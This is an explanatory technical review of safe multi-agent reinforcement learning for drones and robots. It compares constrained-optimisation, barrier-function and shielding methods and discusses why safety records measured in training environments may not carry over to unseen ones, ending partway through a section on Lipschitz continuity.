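# Generalisation of safe multi-agent control policies to unseen environments, and how to score it

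## Safe multi-agent control policies and how they are trained

A multi-agent control policy is a rule that tells several robots, vehicles or software agents what to do while they share a space or a task. It is safe if the agents also stay within limits that their designers set, such as never colliding. In current research the rule is usually a neural network trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). The agents try out actions in a simulator, the simulator returns a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Typical applications are warehouse robots, drone fleets and traffic control. Most training happens in simulated environments that the designers chose, so a clean safety record at the end of training doesn't show that the policy is safe in other environments.

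In a simple example, four palm-sized quadcopters hover at the corners of a square room. Each has to fly to the opposite corner, and their straight routes all cross in the middle. The *state* is the position and velocity of every drone, plus any obstacles, at one instant. Each drone has access to only part of the state, its *observation*, such as its own motion and that of any neighbour within two metres. The *policy* turns that observation into an *action*, here an acceleration command, fifty times a second. The *reward* is the number the simulator returns after each step, which is higher when the drones get closer to their target corners. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when all four drones arrive or time runs out. The *constraint* is that the centres of any two drones must always be at least 20 centimetres apart.

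Now the same thing in symbols. There are $N$ agents, and agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ from its observation $o_i$ with its own policy $\pi_i$. The joint policy is the product

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i),$$

a product because each agent chooses separately. A *scenario* $c$ fixes everything else: the layout of the room, the dynamics of the drones, how many there are, where they start and finish, and how any aircraft outside the team behaves. Two quantities describe how $\pi$ fares in $c$:

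$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad V(\pi, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any agent breaks a constraint during the episode,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$J$ is the expected return, which is the total reward with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. $V$ is the violation indicator. If sensor noise or random action choices make runs of the same scenario differ, $V$ is defined for each run and its average is the probability of a violation. If one swap in a hundred has a collision, the average is 0.01, however many drones collide.

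The drones' policies are trained together, but each drone runs its own policy in flight, an arrangement known as *centralised training with decentralised execution*. Training can use the full state because the simulator holds it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) follows this pattern. Each agent has its own policy network, and the whole team shares one critic, a network that estimates future reward from the full state. The critic isn't needed after training, so each drone carries only its own policy. A single controller commanding all the drones at once would have to choose among far more options. With ten possible commands per drone, four drones have 10,000 joint commands and eight have a hundred million. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) avoids this by improving one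 agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, which for four drones means comparing 40 options. The result may fall short of the best joint policy, because the paper proves only that the method reaches an equilibrium in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Most of the literature treats safety as a budget. Alongside the reward, the simulator issues a non-negative cost $C$ whenever something undesirable happens, and the policy must satisfy

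$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

This is called a *constrained Markov decision process*, or a constrained Markov game when there are several agents. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own costs and limits, whereas *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) uses one cost for the whole team, which suits tasks such as several robots carrying a single load.

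The stricter definition of safety allows no violations. If $h_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s safety margin, for instance the distance to its nearest neighbour minus 20 centimetres, then $h_i(s_t) \ge 0$ must hold for every agent at every time step. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* because, they say, real robots need it. Li and Azizan also argue for it, using the example of self-driving cars, which must avoid collisions at all times, not just on average.

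A policy can satisfy a constraint on expected cost and still crash often. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and the budget $d$ is 0.05. A policy that collides in 4% of episodes has an expected cost of at most 0.04, so it satisfies the constraint, but a team that uses it to fly 200 swaps a day will crash about eight times a day. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a collision at step 300, six seconds after the start, adds only $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ to the cost. A policy that crashed at that step in *every* episode would still be within budget. Zheng and colleagues leave the discount out of their cost so that a violation weighs the same whenever it occurs.

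For unseen environments, a more important property of the budget is that the expectation in $J_C$ averages over starting states from a fixed distribution, under the simulator's own dynamics. Even if a policy meets the budget exactly in the scenarios it trained on, there is no guarantee that it will do so in a different environment, such as a room with a pillar in the middle.

Avoiding all violations may be impossible from the agents' current state. If two drones fly head-on at 2 metres per second each in a corridor too narrow for swerving, and each can brake at 4 metres per second squared, each needs half a metre to stop. They must therefore both begin braking while their centres are at least 1.2 metres apart, and if only one brakes, even that gap is too small. At a distance of one metre, neither has broken the constraint, but a violation is already certain. Li and Azizan therefore look for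 the *controlled invariant set*, the states from which a policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. They do this with a safety value function, which is the smallest discounted margin along the whole future trajectory. If it is non-negative, the team stays safe under that policy.

### Three families of methods

One family puts safety into the training objective. The crudest version subtracts a fixed penalty for each collision, and the size of the penalty then decides how much risk pays. If hurrying through the middle of the room gains 0.5 of reward and adds one percentage point to the chance of a crash, a penalty of 10 makes hurrying the better policy and a penalty of 100 makes it the worse one. Zhang and colleagues report the corresponding dilemma in practice: small penalties leave violations, large ones spoil the task. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ automates the choice. After each round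 $k$ of training the algorithm sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, so the penalty grows while the cost is over budget and shrinks once it is under. MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of the two algorithms that Gu and colleagues propose, adds such multipliers to MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method that keeps each policy update small. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is easy to implement and relatively quick to run but does not guarantee hard constraints.

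In theory, setting $d = 0$ rules out violations, since an average of non-negative costs is zero only if violations have probability zero. But $J_C - d$ can then never be negative, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can only rise, and Zhang and colleagues show that the training gradients grow with it until learning becomes unstable. Their algorithm, Def-MARL, reformulates the problem to avoid multiplying anything by $\lambda$.

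The other algorithm from Gu and colleagues, MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), applies the cost limit within each update. The agents update one at a time in random order, each taking into account the changes made before it. Each agent looks for the policy change with the largest estimated gain in reward, among changes that keep its estimated cost within the limit and stay close to its old policy. If no such change exists, a recovery step lowers the cost and ignores reward. Gu and colleagues prove that if an exact version of this procedure starts within the cost limits, it stays within them and never loses reward from one iteration to the next. The version that runs on neural networks replaces the exact quantities with linear approximations and sampled averages, and they acknowledge that it can produce a policy that breaks the limit. Even the exact theorem limits only expected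 cost, so it does not rule out the eight crashes a day.

Zheng and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on a task in which three simulated agents push a package past one obstacle to a goal. They counted the episodes in which the package arrived without ever touching the obstacle. MACPO managed 0%, MAPPO-Lagrangian 7.0%, and plain MAPPO, which has no safety constraint, 8.8%. Given the spread across six training runs, the last two are tied. Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shared cost, which gives all three agents the same correction when perhaps only one of them needed to push sideways. Their own method, SafeDiSTL, uses the simulator's equations to work out how strongly each agent's action influenced the violation, divides the cost accordingly, and reaches 35.6%. These are a rival's measurements of the older algorithms on one task, though all methods had the same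 number of simulation steps. I would put less weight on the ranking than on the low success rates, since even SafeDiSTL failed in almost two out of three episodes.

A *control barrier function* moves the constraint from the average to the individual step. It is a function $B$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, together with a rule that limits the actions. In discrete time a common form of the rule is

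$$B(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If $B$ is 0.5 now and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the next state must have a value of at least 0.45. The value may shrink towards zero but cannot cross it. For the drones, $B$ has to include speed as well as distance, otherwise the head-on approach in the corridor would count as safe. Writing a valid $B$ by hand for a crowd of interacting agents is hard, so a second family of methods learns it. A network trains on sampled states until it separates safe states from unsafe ones and the policy obeys the rule from one state to the next. A prominent example is GCBF+, which represents nearby agents as a graph. Training directly establishes only that the rule holds, or nearly holds, on the samples, and a guarantee for other states needs a further argument. Gu and colleagues also object that barrier methods depend on supervised learning or on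 particular assumptions about the state space and dynamics, while their own algorithms need neither.

The last family lets the learned policy propose any action, then passes it through a *safety filter*, also known as a shield. The filter checks each action against a fixed rule, often a control barrier function, and replaces any action that fails with the nearest one that passes. Zhang and colleagues note that because engineers build the filter before learning starts, it can guarantee safety during training as well as afterwards. They also note that designing a valid filter takes expert knowledge, more so for teams than for single robots, that methods for constructing one automatically scale poorly, and that the filtered actions may no longer serve the task. For example, if four drones met in the middle of the room, each filter could brake its own drone, and all four would hover there until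 the episode ended, never reaching their corners even though they broke no constraint. The safety guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the filter's model of the drones' motion.

### What the standard benchmarks measure

Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo on top of the physics simulator MuJoCo to test their algorithms. Each agent controls some of the joints of a single body, such as a four-legged ant or a running half-cheetah, which has to move without hitting walls or other hazards. The published results are curves of cost and reward during training, from five random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian bring the cost down to about zero on these curves, while the unconstrained methods keep violating the safety constraints.

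*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a common test bed for single agents and teams, and adopts the idea of the shared body. Its multi-agent comparison covers eight tasks in which the body should run fast without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit is 25 per episode, and each result averages ten evaluation runs over several seeds. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit on one task and MACPO on four, although their theoretical guarantees would suggest the reverse. The cost limit is also lenient here. On the humanoid, MAPPO-Lagrangian counts as compliant with a mean cost of 21.00, although any mean above zero is a failure under the zero-violation definition.

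Neither protocol, as described, tests on held-out environments. Gu and colleagues plot performance on the training tasks. Ji and colleagues run new episodes of the same task, with the same body and speed limit. New seeds change only the random draws within a task, so the scores measure in-distribution performance. The suites leave little room for other tests because the agents control parts of a single body with a fixed set of joints, which rules out adding agents or introducing unfamiliar partners. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* documentation page says that a body can be split among agents in various ways, but that the developers set speed thresholds for only eight of the combinations. Gu and colleagues complained in 2021 that, without a benchmark, nobody could tell how well the barrier and shielding methods generalise, but the benchmark they supplied does not resolve this.

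Some newer work changes the environment between training and testing. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains policies for its two-dimensional tasks with three agents and three obstacles, then tests them with more of each on a map of the same size.

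## In-distribution performance and performance in unseen environments

A policy that passes a test with extra agents and obstacles on a familiar map may still fail in a room with a different layout, or on drones with weaker motors. A claim about "unseen environments" therefore means little unless it specifies what was new and by how much.

### What counts as unseen

Training scenarios usually come from a *generator*, a program that draws the layout, the number of agents, their starting points and all other details from a probability distribution. Suppose the generator for the drones picks a room between 4 and 8 metres wide, puts two, four or eight drones in it and adds up to three pillars in random places. A number called the random seed determines each draw.

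The smallest change from the training environments is a new seed. The pillars are in positions that didn't occur in any training room, but the same program placed them, so the scenario is in-distribution even if the designers held it out of training. A slightly larger change is a new value inside the trained range, such as six drones, or a new combination of trained values, such as eight drones in a small room when the generator only ever put eight drones in large rooms. Both cases are strictly out of distribution because the generator never produces them, but the network only has to interpolate. With sixteen drones it has to extrapolate, because that value is outside the trained range. The largest change is a new kind of element that no setting of the generator could produce, such as a person walking through the room.

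These degrees of novelty apply to each part of a scenario separately:

| What changes | Value outside the trained range | New kind of element |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Ten pillars | A narrow doorway |
| Number and density of agents | Sixteen drones | Drones that join in mid-flight |
| Physical dynamics | Half the braking power | Wind, if the simulator had none |
| Goals | Targets 20 metres away | Patrolling a wall instead of reaching a corner |
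| Moving obstacles | A cart at twice the trained speed | A person who stops and turns back |
| Policies of other agents | Neighbours that pass closer than any in training | Drones running another company's software |

The number of agents is easy to confuse with their density, and a report that a policy "scales to sixteen agents" can describe a test that increases both or only the number. Suppose the policy is trained with four drones scattered at random in a room 4 metres wide. A drone in the middle has on average two or three neighbours within its two-metre sensing range. With sixteen drones in a room 8 metres wide, the average is about three, so each drone's observations are much the same as in training. With sixteen drones in the original room, the drone in the middle has about twelve neighbours, which is unlike anything in training.

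A change in the number of objects can also stop a policy from running. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *ADAPT* (AAAI 2026) that most multi-agent networks accept a fixed number of inputs, so designers have to rebuild and retrain them when the number of objects changes. Reserving spare inputs wastes computation in small scenarios and still fails once there are more objects than inputs. Networks that treat each neighbour as a separate item in a list of any length avoid this problem, but they may still respond badly to the input.

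*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation to other agents' policies. *Weak generalisation* means coping with a new pairing of agents that both took part in training but never met. *Strong generalisation* means coping with agents that were absent from training, although the definition allows the system to watch a few of their episodes first. Grover and colleagues trained a network to condense an agent's recorded behaviour into a short list of numbers, and used these lists to predict the results of wrestling matches between simulated robots. One version predicted 73% of outcomes correctly for unseen pairings and 56% for unseen wrestlers.

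They also measured how much a policy's reward drops with unfamiliar partners. In their cooperative task, a "speaker" agent receives the colour of a target landmark and sends a short binary message to a "listener", which has to move to that landmark. The closer the listener gets to the landmark, the higher their shared reward. The speakers learned with MADDPG, an early algorithm for centralised training in which each agent's critic receives the observations and actions of all agents. Their average reward was −11.66 with the six listeners they had trained with and −18.99 with four new ones. When the speaker also received the list of numbers describing its current listener, the average reward with new listeners rose to −17.20 at best, so most of the drop remained.

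### Changes during the episode, and adaptation

In all these cases the scenario may stay the same throughout an episode. In a *dynamic* environment it changes during the episode, for example when a door closes, a gust of wind arrives, or a neighbouring drone switches to a different policy. A policy might handle a room whose door is open or closed from the start, and still fail when the door opens or closes partway through. Its earlier observations are now misleading, and the drone is in a state that the policy would have avoided under the new conditions. If a door closes 40 centimetres in front of a drone that needs half a metre to stop, a collision is unavoidable, as it was in the narrow corridor. A fair test has to separate such violations from those that a better policy would have prevented.

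A cart that circles the room is part of the state, and a policy trained around such carts can learn to predict them, so moving obstacles alone do not make an environment dynamic in this sense. A change in the rule that governs their movement is a harder test of the policy.

A policy can keep working after its environment changes if it is robust enough that the same response still works, for instance because it always keeps a wide margin. It can also adapt, either through memory or through further learning. A network with memory can detect that recent braking commands slowed the drone less than usual and start braking earlier, with all its parameters frozen. Zero-shot evaluation therefore allows adaptation by memory but rules out further learning, in which the parameters change in response to new experience.

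Adaptation takes time, and a single average hides what happens during that time. Suppose the change comes at time $t_c$, $g_t$ measures recent task performance, $n_t$ counts the violations at step $t$, and $g^*$ is the performance that a policy trained for the new conditions would reach. One way to define the two missing measures is

$$T_{\text{rec}} = \min\{k \ge 0 : g_t \ge 0.9\,g^* \text{ for all } t \ge t_c + k\}, \qquad N_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{t=t_c}^{t_c+T_{\text{rec}}} n_t.$$

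$T_{\text{rec}}$ is the recovery time and $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of violations before recovery. If the team never recovers, violations are counted until the end of the test. The threshold of 0.9 is a choice. Measuring against $g^*$ is fairer than against the old level because drones that have lost half their braking power cannot safely fly as fast as before.

A team that keeps learning during deployment might collide in 20% of its first 50 flights after conditions change and in 1% of the next 950, or about 20 collisions in 1,000 flights. A second team with a frozen policy that collides in 2% of flights throughout would also have 20. But about half of the first team's collisions happen in its first 50 flights, so if conditions changed every 50 flights, it would collide ten times as often as the second team.

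Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "adaptability" more broadly. They argue that the literature uses scalability, robustness, generalisation and transferability inconsistently, and propose a framework with three parts. *Learning adaptability* is the training algorithm's ability to keep working when the designers change the number of agents, the way rewards are shared or the timing of updates. An algorithm that can learn a four-drone swap in one run and a forty-drone swap in another has this ability, even if the four-drone policy does not work for forty. *Policy adaptability* is the finished policy's ability to generalise across related tasks, roles and team structures without retraining. *Scenario-driven adaptability* concerns whether the test bed contains diverse and representative challenges.

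The survey gives independent learning, in which each agent trains only on its own observations, full marks for learning adaptability in every column, including population size and asynchronous operation. This rating covers only where the algorithm can train, and Hu and colleagues say that independent learners often coordinate poorly. They also say that safe multi-agent methods mostly assume that all agents act in step, and fail when update rates vary or messages arrive late. In a tenth of a second, two drones, each flying at 2 metres per second towards the other, close a gap of 40 centimetres, which is twice the minimum separation. None of the framework's three definitions mentions constraints, so a policy that kept reaching its goals while colliding more often could still count as adaptable.

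### Why a good in-distribution record is not enough

The case for separate tests rests on four premises. To begin with, training optimises an average. The algorithm looks for the policy with the best expected result over the training distribution,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P}\big[J(\pi, c)\big],$$

subject to whatever constraint the designers add, which is usually an average too. A scenario that $P$ never produces has no influence on the result, and a rare one has little. If narrow rooms make up 1% of training and the policy crashes in every one of them, its overall violation rate need only be 1%.

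Second, a policy can do well on the training scenarios by relying on cues that fail elsewhere. If the only pillar always stands in the centre of the room, "turn right after two metres" works as well as "turn away from the pillar", and nothing in the reward favours the better rule. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained single agents on Procgen, their suite of 16 simple video games with procedurally generated levels. Every episode started at the same level and followed a fixed sequence, moving to the next level after each success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. Tests with randomly chosen sequences showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

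The third premise, which is specific to teams, is that agents that train together adapt to each other's habits. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three MADDPG agents to cover three landmarks, one agent to each, without colliding. After 100,000 training episodes, the agents had favourite landmarks. In the run the paper presents in detail, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes, and in those episodes the third agent went to the third landmark 99% of the time. The experimenters then replaced two of the agents with simple programs that always went straight to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free for the remaining agent.

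If the free landmark was the agent's favourite, the three agents covered every landmark in 65% to 78% of episodes, better than the original team. If it was the agent's least favourite, they succeeded in only 2% or 3%. The new partners were entirely predictable and the physical setting was unchanged, so the failure came from the agent's habit. The average over all nine combinations of agent and free landmark is about 33%, which looks like a moderate decline from 48% even though some combinations failed almost every time. Matiisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five training runs. Success rates with familiar and unfamiliar partners became about equal when they shuffled the order in which agents appeared in each other's observations, so that no agent could count on a particular partner's behaviour. Training with several alternative versions of each agent did not close the gap.

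Finally, a control policy acts in a closed loop, so its mistakes change its later inputs. An image classifier that errs once in a thousand pictures gets the next picture regardless. A drone that errs finds itself somewhere else, and has to choose its next action from there. Suppose that in a new room each drone has a chance of 0.001 per step of making an error that takes it into a state unlike any in training. Over a 300-step episode, the chance that this happens at least once is

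$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26.$$

For four drones whose errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is $1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$. In a team, one drone's error also spreads, because a drone in an unusual place gives its neighbours unusual observations. This premise holds less well for reinforcement learning than for policies that only copy recorded demonstrations, since a learner in a simulator experiences the results of its own mistakes and can practise recovering from them. But it practises only on the mistakes that arise in the training scenarios, and a new layout or a weaker motor causes different ones.

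The four premises establish that a policy with a good training record could either succeed or fail in a new environment, so the record cannot replace a test.

### How much worse can it get?

There is one general limit on the damage. Let $v(c)$ be the probability that the policy violates a constraint in scenario $c$, let $P$ be the distribution of training scenarios and let $Q$ be the distribution of test scenarios. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of scenarios. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The difference between the two violation rates is

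$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[v] = \sum_c \big(Q(c) - P(c)\big)\,v(c) \;\le \sum_{c:\,Q(c) > P(c)} \big(Q(c) - P(c)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The inequality drops the scenarios that have become rarer. Their terms are negative or zero, so the sum can only rise or stay the same. It also replaces $v(c)$ by its maximum of 1 in the scenarios that have become more common. Hence

$$\text{test violation rate} \;\le\; \text{training violation rate} + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

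With a training rate of 1% and a distance of 0.1, the test rate can be as high as 11%.

Such an increase is possible. Suppose one test room in ten has a doorway, no training room had one, and the policy crashes in every doorway. If the other 90% of rooms follow the training distribution, the test violation rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 10\% = 10.9\%$. It reaches the full 11% if the rooms with doorways replace only rooms in which the policy never crashed. A shift of the same distance can also raise the rate much less. Suppose crowded rooms rise from 20% of scenarios to 30%, and the policy crashes in 5% of crowded rooms and in no others. The distance is again 0.1, but the violation rate rises only from 1% to 1.5%.

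The bound uses no information about the policy, so it holds for any policy but is weak. If every test room has a doorway and no training room does, the distance is 1 and the bound allows a violation rate of 100%. The bound also requires the true violation rate over everything the generator can produce. A rate measured only on the 500 training rooms is not a substitute, because the distribution over those rooms has a distance of almost 1 from a generator with millions of possible rooms, even though only the seeds differ. For real buildings and streets, the distance is unknown.

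### Measured drops

In *Universal Policies to Learn Them All*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2019) trained four simulated bodyguards with MADDPG to shield a person from ten bystanders. Their four scenarios differ in layout and crowd behaviour: random landmarks, a shopping mall, a street, and a "pie-in-the-face" scene in which most of the crowd stays behind a line while unruly bystanders try to approach. The score is the threat that remains despite the bodyguards, accumulated over the episode, so lower is better. They tested each policy in every scenario for 100 episodes. Their results matrix has no axis labels, but only the following reading fits their statement that policies did worse outside the scenario they were trained in.

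| Tested in | Trained: random landmarks | Trained: shopping mall | Trained: street | Trained: pie in the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random landmarks | 1.39 | 3.49 | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| Shopping mall | 1.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| Street | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 2.64 |
| Pie in the face | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The policy trained in the pie-in-the-face scenario had a perfect record there, but in the street scenario it left more than eight times as much threat as the specialist, the policy trained in that scenario. The loss from moving a policy between two scenarios depends heavily on the direction of the move. The policy trained among randomly placed landmarks came close to the specialists in every scenario, which suggests that variety in training helped it. Sheikh and Bölöni propose a single policy that receives a label for the current scenario. This policy outperformed the specialists,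 but they restrict it to known scenarios, and a fifth scenario would have no label.

Smaller changes can also reduce performance. Azad, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on short football situations and then changed the starting positions, for example by moving a two-player attack from the left side of the pitch to the right. The formations and the other players' behaviour stayed the same. Performance fell clearly in most attacking situations. One agent averaged a goal difference of about 0.6 out of a maximum of 1 in training, but failed to carry this over to the mirrored version. The defending agents' performance fell less. Azad and colleagues suspect this is because the defenders had trained on a wider range of starting positions, but didn't run an experiment to confirm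 it.

They also tested a ready-made agent that won full matches by an average of 6.99 goals. In a new situation with two unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal, its average goal difference was 0.1. These figures are not directly comparable because the new situation ends at the first goal, which limits the goal difference to 1. A fairer comparison for the 0.1 is the 0.67 that the same agent averaged after five million more training steps on a mirrored version of the situation. That improvement came from further learning, and the 0.67 does not reflect how the agent performed during that training.

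Newer algorithms have since overtaken those used in these studies, but recent methods built for generalisation still show large drops in performance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their method, also called ADAPT, on battles in the game StarCraft and tested it with frozen parameters on larger battles. When trained with three soldiers on each side, it won 98.75% of training battles but only 47.16% of battles with five on each side. A policy trained with five on each side dropped less when tested with seven, from 98.13% to 85.76%. When trained with three and tested with five, a rival method called OPT won slightly more training battles than ADAPT, 99.13%, but just 15.11% of the larger ones, so choosing between the two by training results would have meant picking the one that did worse in larger battles.

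New scenarios are not always harder. In a chasing game from the same paper, an ADAPT team trained with four predators and two prey caught all the prey in 83.2% of episodes, and in 97.7% with eight predators and four prey. Part of any change in score therefore reflects the difficulty of the new scenario rather than the policy's ability to generalise. All of these results measure goals, wins, captures or remaining threat, and none counts violations of a separate safety constraint. They show that performance can collapse in new scenarios, but not how often safety also collapses.

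### Can enough variety make every case in-distribution?

These policies may have trained on too few kinds of environment. If the generator covered enough layouts, team sizes and partners, every realistic case would be in-distribution, and a good in-distribution record would be enough. Designers of robot controllers often randomise the physics of their simulators for this reason, a technique called domain randomisation.

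Procgen provides the most direct test. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on new levels. With small sets, agents in almost every game scored far better on the training levels than on the new ones. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain size, larger sets also improved the training score in many games, apparently because what an agent learned on one level helped it on others. Larger networks generalised better too.

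The objection therefore holds for new seeds, since an agent trained on enough levels from a generator can do as well on new levels from that generator as on its training levels. The curves provide no evidence about other kinds of unseen environment, because the training and test levels came from the same program. They also measure the average game score of single agents, so they don't show whether violations would fall along the same curve. Experiments on catastrophes in unseen gridworlds have examined that question.

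The first obstacle to extending the generator to cover every kind of novelty is the number of combinations. If a scenario has six parts with ten settings each, there are a million combinations, not counting the placement of random pillars. Training needn't include them all, because networks can interpolate between many of them, but a held-out test is needed to measure how far they can do so.

Other agents' policies are even harder to cover, because no obvious program generates all the ways a neighbour might behave. Matiisen and colleagues make this point about their own results. Training with a wide variety of partners would in principle solve the problem, but they knew of no automatic and general way to produce that variety. They also doubted that an existing technique for generating diverse behaviour would have produced partners as simple as their fixed-landmark programs.

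*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tried to produce the variety from the training process. The method saves copies of the agents' policies throughout training, ranks them by the reward they achieved, and fills some training episodes with agents drawn from different ranks, so that weak and strong policies play together. It was tested on six tasks from Melting Pot, a suite for evaluating agents among unfamiliar partners. The physical setting stayed the same, the tested agents' parameters were frozen, and their partners were policies they had never encountered. The method improved on plain MAPPO by up to about 402% on average. That percentage needs some caution because most of the comparison methods did poorly in half of the tasks, and even a small gain over a low score can be a large percentage.

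When Qiu and colleagues kept the store of old policies but drew from it without regard to rank, the score in a task that rewards pure coordination fell from 0.76 to 0.22. The result therefore depended on how often each kind of partner appeared, and a varied supply alone was not enough. All the partners in the store also come from the same training run, so they may not resemble another company's drones.

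Even if the generator covered every possible scenario, an average violation rate could hide failures in rare ones. Suppose a dangerous arrangement, such as three drones meeting in a doorway, occurs in one scenario in 10,000. A policy that always crashes there adds only 0.01 percentage points to its violation rate, an increase that few training runs would reveal. A training set of 10,000 scenarios, as large as the ones some Procgen agents needed, would contain the arrangement once on average, with a 37% chance of not containing it at all.

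## Why safety can fail to generalise when task skill does

A drone in an unfamiliar room can fail by never finding its corner or by flying into another drone. Some evidence suggests that these two kinds of failure don't always increase together, so a test of task success may not be even a rough test of safety. According to a recent theory, this can happen because the right safe behaviour can change more sharply from one task to the next than behaviour that ignores safety.

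Losses in task success and safety are hard to compare. Suppose that in a new room the success rate falls from 95% to 80% and the collision rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. The success rate changes by more percentage points, but collisions become twenty times as common. A study needs to measure the two losses separately or use a measure that applies equally to both.

### Lava in unseen gridworlds

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted catastrophes separately from acceptable failures. Their first test world was a five-by-five grid with one agent, one goal and one square of lava. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal (a reward of 1), stepped into the lava (a reward of −1) or reached the limit of 50 steps. They treated stepping into the lava as a catastrophe and running out of steps as an acceptable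 failure. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained them for a million episodes on a fixed set of grids, then froze their parameters and tested them on new grids from the same generator. Even after training on 1,000 grids, a plain DQN walked into the lava on some of the new ones.

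Two modifications reduced these catastrophes significantly, even with few training grids. In the first, the agent averaged the estimates of an ensemble of nine DQNs with different starting weights. In one of the paper's examples, one of the nine would have stepped into the lava, but the average favoured another action. The second added a "blocker", a separate network trained on records of which actions had ended in lava. It blocked any action it classified as catastrophic, and the agent then tried its next choice. If every action was blocked, the episode ended.

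In the second test world, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Letting the five agents vote, or averaging their preferences, did not significantly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels, though it helped slightly with 10 training levels. The researchers suspect the delay between mistake and catastrophe explains this. In the gridworld, a wrong action leads to lava in one step, but in CoinRun a bad jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air. OATML, their research group at Oxford, suggests in a blog post that averaging also makes the agent's actions inconsistent from one step to the next. The CoinRun comparison did not include a blocker, and the kind used in the gridworld would have helped little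 because it recognises only the action immediately before the danger.

Disagreement within the ensemble still helped predict catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five agents' estimates of future reward into a score, $U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$, and imagined that the agent would call for human help whenever the score crossed a threshold. They tested the score on 1,000 unseen levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including $\sigma$ improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead is of limited use in this game because the agent may already be in the air.

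These experiments show that safety can fail on new seeds, but not that safety transfers worse than skill, since no method solved all the unseen grids either. The two did differ in a comparison between agents that saw the whole grid from the start and agents that uncovered it through a window of three by three squares. Seeing the whole grid raised the share of unseen grids that agents solved, but the share ending in lava was similar.

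A newer study covers more algorithms but separates safety from task skill less well. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe single-agent algorithms to recommend insulin doses and meals to a simulated diabetes patient, then tested them on nine unseen patients. Their main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. For seven algorithms, this share fell by between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points on the new patients. For the eighth, it rose by 2 points, but from only 37% on the training patient. Keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement here, so the drop could equally be a loss of skill.

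### Safe behaviour as a harder function of the task

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that part of the problem lies in safety itself and would remain with better training. They treat the correct controller as a function of the task, and ask how sharply it changes when the task changes slightly. If $K(\theta)$ is the correct controller for task $\theta$, the *Lipschitz constant* of $K$ is the largest ratio between the two changes:

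$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{\theta_1 \ne \theta_2} \frac{\lVert K(\theta_1) - K(\theta_2) \rVert}{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert}.$$

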